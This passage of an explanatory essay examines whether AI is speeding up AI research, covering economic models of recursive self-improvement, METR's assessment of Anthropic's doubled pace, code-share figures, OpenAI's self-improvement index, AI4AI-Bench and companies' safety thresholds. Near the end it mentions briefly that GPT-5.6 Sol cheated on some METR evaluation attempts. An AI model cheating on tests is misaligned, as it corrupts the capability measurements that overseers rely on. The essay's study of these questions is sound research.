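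Some algorithms may be useful only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A represents algorithms and T computing power. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing more until the company buys more computers. They cite evidence that past algorithmic advances have helped more at large scales. This may be because companies kept expanding and looked for methods to match. If so, researchers with fixed hardware might find different methods.

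Training a leading model also takes time, often months. Eth and Davidson reply that part of each efficiency gain could be used to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, all the runs together take no more than eight months. But the part used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the models, so long training runs would slow an intelligence explosion and might prevent one.

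### Is AI research a narrow field?

The argument concerns a system that is good at AI research and little else. Erdil and Barnett doubt that such a system could do all of a researcher's job, because research takes much more than abstract reasoning. They list 14 tasks of medical scientists and judge that reasoning alone would be enough for six, including only one of the five most important. They expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers.

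Medical science is not a close match for AI research, which involves no tissue samples or toxic materials. The other examples apply better. An AI researcher has to keep a long project on course, use unfamiliar software and coordinate with a team, and a system that can do all this could probably do many office jobs too. Full automation of AI research may therefore require a fairly general system, though partial automation does not. Anthropic's reports of strong execution and weaker judgement suggest that AI systems will not gain all the skills at once.

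AI research is a narrow field that requires broad skills. It excludes law and poetry but includes coding, statistics, experimental design and the choice of what to study. The argument can start with a narrow system if "narrow" means limited to one field, but a system limited to one skill would soon stall, as the bottleneck calculation shows.

Erdil and Barnett's larger claim is that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work. They estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20% of American labour productivity growth since 1988, or 0.4 of the 1.9 percentage points a year. They may well be right about the economy, but their claim does not refute steps 1 to 3, which concern what makes AI better. An AI laboratory could improve its own methods very quickly while the wider economy changed slowly.

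Broad usefulness could still be part of the loop by paying for computers. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model so that more capable AI raises economic output or a company's revenue, which finances more chips and data. If computing power is the bottleneck, an AI that earns money in law and medicine may contribute more to its successor than one that only writes better training code, and AI research would no longer be the one domain that matters. For now, companies finance much of their spending from outside investment, so the connection between usefulness and computing power depends heavily on what investors expect future AI models to earn.

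### Friction, and goals that are hard to measure

*Lossy self-improvement* (2026), from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement: the loop is closed, each generation brings larger gains than the last, and no friction builds up. Lambert accepts that models are improving themselves but expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

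Coordinating many agents is one source of friction. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert adds that agents running similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and that people will keep deciding who gets expensive computing time. Agents that delegate to other agents could remove the shortage of tasks, but they would not make the solutions more varied.

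In the economists' terms, friction lowers the elasticities, and enough of it would keep the total below 1. That would rule out self-sustaining acceleration but not recursive self-improvement in the stricter sense. Friction inside one company may matter less if companies share what they learn. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models research by several organisations and finds that shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is.

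Lambert's objection about the kind of research AI can automate is more damaging to the argument. An agent can lower a single error measure, but people don't always find the resulting model more useful. The best researchers make many improvements work together. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without harming the model elsewhere. An agent that tunes a model for one benchmark gets little practice at this.

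Some evidence supports the worry about easily measured tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which agents sped up the training of a small language model cheaply at first but ran out of improvements much sooner than people did. However, this result covers only the agents tested, and a better model might recognise improvements that they missed. Lambert himself expects AI to move on from writing kernels to choosing model designs, and mainly doubts that it will find the new approaches needed after that.

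This problem affects step 4 as well. Cunningham and colleagues divide capabilities into C₁, which help to improve algorithms, and C₂, which are useful in the wider economy. Only C₁ appears in the condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate:

ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub> + ε<sub>Ȧ,C₁</sub> × ε<sub>C₁,A</sub> > 1

For broad capabilities to accelerate, the total plus the percentage change in ε<sub>C₂,A</sub> for each 1% rise in A must exceed 1. This extra term is negative if better algorithms do less and less for broad abilities. If the total is 1.2 and the extra term is −0.4, for example, the research accelerates but the broad abilities do not. This could happen if a laboratory's models became very good at optimising code while medicine remained short of good training data.

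Companies' aim of building general models therefore does not guarantee general gains. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in areas where results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as software, games and mathematics. They add that it could broaden if, for example, a narrow research system discovered a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help in medicine as well as in code.

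### Does a kernel or a coding score inherit the argument?

The argument applies to a gain in one part of AI research only to the extent that the part limits overall progress, and only if the improved system then works on the next improvement. In the economists' model, the strength of a loop is the product of all the elasticities along it, so if any elasticity is zero, the loop's strength is zero. AlphaZero's skill at chess has no effect on the discovery of better algorithms, so its loop through AI research has a strength of zero.

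The kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up took up about 5% of Gemini's training time, so a 1% gain in its efficiency cuts training time by only about 0.05%. If AI could improve only that kernel, the rest of the loop would have to be about 20 times as strong as in a loop that improved all of training. And if a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, its efficiency can at most double. They call the likely result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that ends when the parts AI cannot improve start to dominate.

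So the argument applies very little to a faster kernel by itself. It applies more to AlphaEvolve if Google puts the savings into better models, because AlphaEvolve can go on to improve other programs.

A gain in coding score can have a larger effect, because coding is a larger part of research, but this effect also fades. After the tenfold speedup in the bottleneck example, coding takes only about 9% of the remaining time, so doubling its speed would make research just 5% faster. The next large gain would have to come from better judgement or cheaper experiments, which a coding benchmark does not measure.

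The score must also reflect the kind of coding that AI research requires. Hidden tests checked the Darwin Gödel Machine's repairs, but AI researchers often write code for experiments whose correct results nobody knows. An agent could become much better at repairs that tests can check without making those experiments any faster.

An AI company could test this by randomly assigning some of its research teams an agent with a higher coding score while the others keep the old agent. It would give all the teams equal computing budgets and compare how much each group improved its training algorithms. If the teams with the higher-scoring agent made no more progress than the others, the higher score would be only a task gain, even though coding is part of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues list a randomised trial of the productivity gained from extra capabilities among the data they would like.

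## How much AI speeds up AI research: the measurements

Without a randomised trial, researchers have to infer AI's effect on AI research from other evidence. They can measure the pace of progress by looking at how fast a company's models improve. They can also look at how much of the company's code the models write or how well the models do on research tasks, though neither measures the pace directly.

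### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

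METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives these figures, where 1 would mean no change in pace:

| Estimate | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
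| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

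The index covers many subjects, so the faster gains are not confined to AI research. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. It is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work. The benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure.

Readers can't check the central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which economists need for models like those of Cunningham and colleagues. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing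 it might not have settled the question.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would without AI. If the new pace is 1.3, METR's lower figure, the same calculation gives about 1.2 times, and if it is 3, about 2.1 times.

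METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of it, in late 2025. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that one such factor was training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's pace of progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, and it may have been getting the same benefit from reasoning training.

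This is a serious alternative that the public data cannot rule out. It also fits the lower estimate of 1.4, because a company that is catching up will speed up more than the field as a whole. To answer it, METR would have to rely on its evidence about what AI contributes inside the company, but Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

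Even if AI caused most of the doubling, the speedup could have been a single step. A pace that jumped from 1 to 2 in October 2025 and stayed there would produce the same total progress over the following year as one that climbed steadily from 1 to 3. In the toy model, a steady climb suggests that each better model is still raising the pace, while a flat pace after the jump suggests that the coupling has faded. Nostalgebraist describes a trend for Anthropic that is roughly straight after the break, though the data are sparse and noisy.

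Many readers of the assessment expect the acceleration to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but the measured doubling alone does not show that the acceleration will continue.

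### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute, and AI researchers directly improve only the algorithms. Let a be the share of past progress that came from algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

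(1 + a)/a

This is 3 if half of past progress came from algorithms and 2.5 if two thirds did, which matches Cotra's range of roughly 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other, so that research output grows with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling output then takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, Cotra estimates that it would take about ten times the labour, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast, though this figure is very uncertain.

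Cotra's square-root assumption corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1, at which a 2.5-fold rise in research output takes about six times the labour. At 0.7, the value for American manufacturing, it would take about 12 times. At 0.5 it would be impossible, because no amount of labour could more than double the output. A doubled pace, if AI really caused nearly all of it, is therefore some evidence against the tightest version of the compute bottleneck. The evidence is weak because AI can also save computing power directly, for example by tuning kernels, which doesn't require replacing experiments with labour.

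Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold, close to Cotra's figure. Such reports have been weak evidence in the past. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier fourfold figure would mean on one reading. Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay describes a speedup of that size as very unlikely.

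### Claude's share of the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. This share is easier to measure than the pace of progress, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose that engineers used to merge 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 80 lines and the engineers write 20, Claude's share is 80% and total output has not changed. If the engineers still write 100 lines and Claude adds 400, its share is also 80%, but total output is five times as high.

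Anthropic's other figures are closer to the second case. Its typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in earlier years, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that all these numbers are the company's own and unaudited. If people write a fifth of that code, they still write about 1.6 times as much as they used to. Most of Claude's code therefore adds to what people would have written instead of replacing it.

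Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the figure implies for a researcher's total output, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025 (Kwa 2026). Every economic model he tried put the gain above twofold. Others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

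The gain in research output depends on the quality of the code. Suppose that coding and all other research work matter equally, and that research output is the square root of their product. Eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If Claude's code is so wordy that eight of its lines do the work of three old ones, the multiple is only √3, or about 1.7. The line count also doesn't measure whether the extra code contributed to better models, since engineers may have written tools and tests they would once have skipped as not worth the time.

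### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI measures its models directly on research work with an internal index it labels "RSI", for recursive self-improvement. The tasks are based on the company's own research: debugging research systems, speeding up kernels, tuning training recipes, running experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026, scored 57.9%. The Decoder reports the difference as 16.2 points, which is about 28% of the gap between GPT-5.5's score and 100%.

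These tasks are much closer to AI research than the repairs that the Darwin Gödel Machine practised on. The index is also broad within its field, so a model could not do well by learning only to write kernels. But the 16-point rise is a task gain, and it does not show how much GPT-5.5 helped OpenAI's staff train Sol. To show recursion, OpenAI would have to measure how much each model contributed to the next one and find that the contribution was growing.

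In one demonstration that comes closer to this, Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller and cheaper model in the same family, from what OpenAI described as a fairly underspecified prompt. (Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.) Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that this might previously have occupied a team of senior researchers, and that "the automated researcher is pretty close". The instructions covered the training settings, the choice of chips, and how to launch and check the job, so Sol was probably following a familiar procedure more than inventing one. The demonstration is good evidence that a model can do a large part of the work of training another model, but a recursive loop requires the new model to be a better researcher than the one that trained it, and Luna is weaker than Sol.

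### Can agents design better training algorithms?

OpenAI's index gives one score for several kinds of research. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the design of training algorithms, because they think most of any compounding must come from it. The chip eventually limits the gains from faster kernels, but a better training algorithm benefits every later run, including the one that produces the next agent.

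They froze ten research repositories, each containing a working method for training or modifying a model. An agent gets one of them and proceeds as follows:

1. It has four hours on one AI chip to read the code, rewrite it and try out ideas against a cheap test.
2. It hands in only the code, without any model it has trained.
3. The researchers run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours.
4. A hidden test scores the resulting model. The original code goes through the same procedure for comparison.

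A score of 0.1 means that the agent matched the original method, and 1 means a perfect result. For a result m better than the original result b, with a perfect result p, the score is

0.1 + 0.9 × (m − b)/(p − b)

If the original method produces a model that solves 20% of its problems and the agent's version produces one that solves 40%, the agent has closed a quarter of the gap between 20% and 100% and scores 0.325.

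Six systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made 290 attempts at various levels of reasoning effort. The average score was 0.166, and Opus 5 did best with 0.250. In 124 attempts, or 43%, the agent scored below the original method. The results varied enormously between tasks:

| What the code does | Original result | Best result | Attempts that beat the original (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
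| Trains a small model to program | 12.7% | 13.8% | 2 |
| Trains a small model on mathematics | 43.6% | 44.9% | 5 |
| Trains an agent to solve a board puzzle | 17.0% | 100% | 17 |
| Removes weights from a language model (prediction error, lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 27 |

The first two tasks most resemble building a better coding or reasoning model, and the agents hardly improved the results on them. The perfect scores on the puzzle came from agents that replaced trial-and-error learning with imitation. They generated puzzle positions, worked out the best move in each and trained the model to copy it. This only works where a program can compute the right answer, and no such program exists for most open research problems. The puzzle also accounts for about a third of the total score of the best single configuration, Opus 5 at medium effort. Without the puzzle, that score would fall from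 0.288 to 0.209.

Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 changed only how training ran, such as its length or settings. The other 122 changed how a model learns, for instance by altering the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) or the rule for updating weights. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Without the puzzle, the gap narrows to 0.182 versus 0.128.

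More reasoning effort made agents much more willing to touch the learning method:

| Reasoning effort | Submissions that changed how the model learns (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Low | 39 |
| Medium | 33 |
| High | 49 |
| Extra high | 65 |
| Maximum | 64 |

The average score rose from 0.094 at the lowest effort to 0.196 at the highest. Chi and colleagues conclude that effort helps mainly by getting agents to attempt the changes that matter. They acknowledge that stronger systems attempted such changes more often anyway, so general skill may explain part of the difference in scores.

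The low scores may understate the agents' ability. A perfect score is impossible on some tasks, since no model can predict every word of a text with certainty. The benchmark also includes no human attempts, and good researchers with four hours and one chip might also score about 0.2. The comparison with the original code is more useful, and it shows that the agents sometimes find large improvements but often make the method worse.

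AI4AI-Bench tests an ability that recursive self-improvement would need, but the models that the agents train are small and do no research themselves, so the training doesn't improve the agents. AIDE² did rewrite a research agent, but it didn't change how the underlying model was trained.

### Safety thresholds for AI research

AI companies' safety policies treat these measurements as possible triggers for stronger precautions. Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's paraphrase, two conditions must hold:

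- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The automation of AI research plausibly explains this, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's, which reserves its "Critical" level for fully automated AI research, requires the AI doing the research to have general intelligence. Breadth matters to Anthropic's threshold in the resulting progress, because the threshold measures how fast capabilities improve overall. A system that did only AI research could trigger it by making Anthropic's general models improve faster.

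Anthropic's threshold has already proved hard to apply. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company called the speedup from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

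On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned where the company expects its research to go, not a single model.

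The measurements are also too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, since the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. The second condition adds a further difficulty because, as Cotra paraphrases the policy, it requires only that AI plausibly explain the acceleration. If AI alone had to double the pace, METR's central figures, at about 1.7, would fall short.

OpenAI's assessments put its mid-2026 models well below full automation of AI research. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches even the "High" level for self-improvement, the one below Critical. A model can therefore score 57.9% on OpenAI's self-improvement index without reaching that level. In June, METR (2026) had likewise concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. After discarding attempts in which Sol had cheated, METR estimated that the model could handle software tasks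 that take people about 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Because this estimate was so uncertain, METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

### Whose self-improvement?

The doubled pace that METR reports is for Anthropic as a whole, including its staff, chips and models. The critic Salvaggio reasonably questions what the "self" in self-improvement is when a company's staff and its models share the loop. The term doesn't yet describe a model, because METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Applied to the company, the term is too broad, since companies have always used their products and tools to make better ones.

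The structural sense of "self" in *From AGI to ASI* avoids the problem. It seems the most sensible reading of Anthropic's case, and METR's estimate of the pace doesn't depend on calling the company a self. But this sense makes credit harder to assign. On METR's central figures, progress would fall from 2 to 1.2 without AI, a loss of 40%. Without staff, it would probably fall close to zero. The two losses add up to more than 100% because AI and staff depend on each other, so AI can be responsible for 80% of the acceleration without doing 80% of the work.

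The stricter definition of recursive self-improvement requires the models' part in this process to grow. Anthropic could test this by adapting the randomised trial of coding agents so that teams work with models from several generations. If each newer generation produced a larger improvement, that would be evidence that the models were becoming better at improving AI, even though people were still involved. Equal improvements across generations would suggest that the faster pace had other causes, such as better-organised staff or a training method that Anthropic adopted late.
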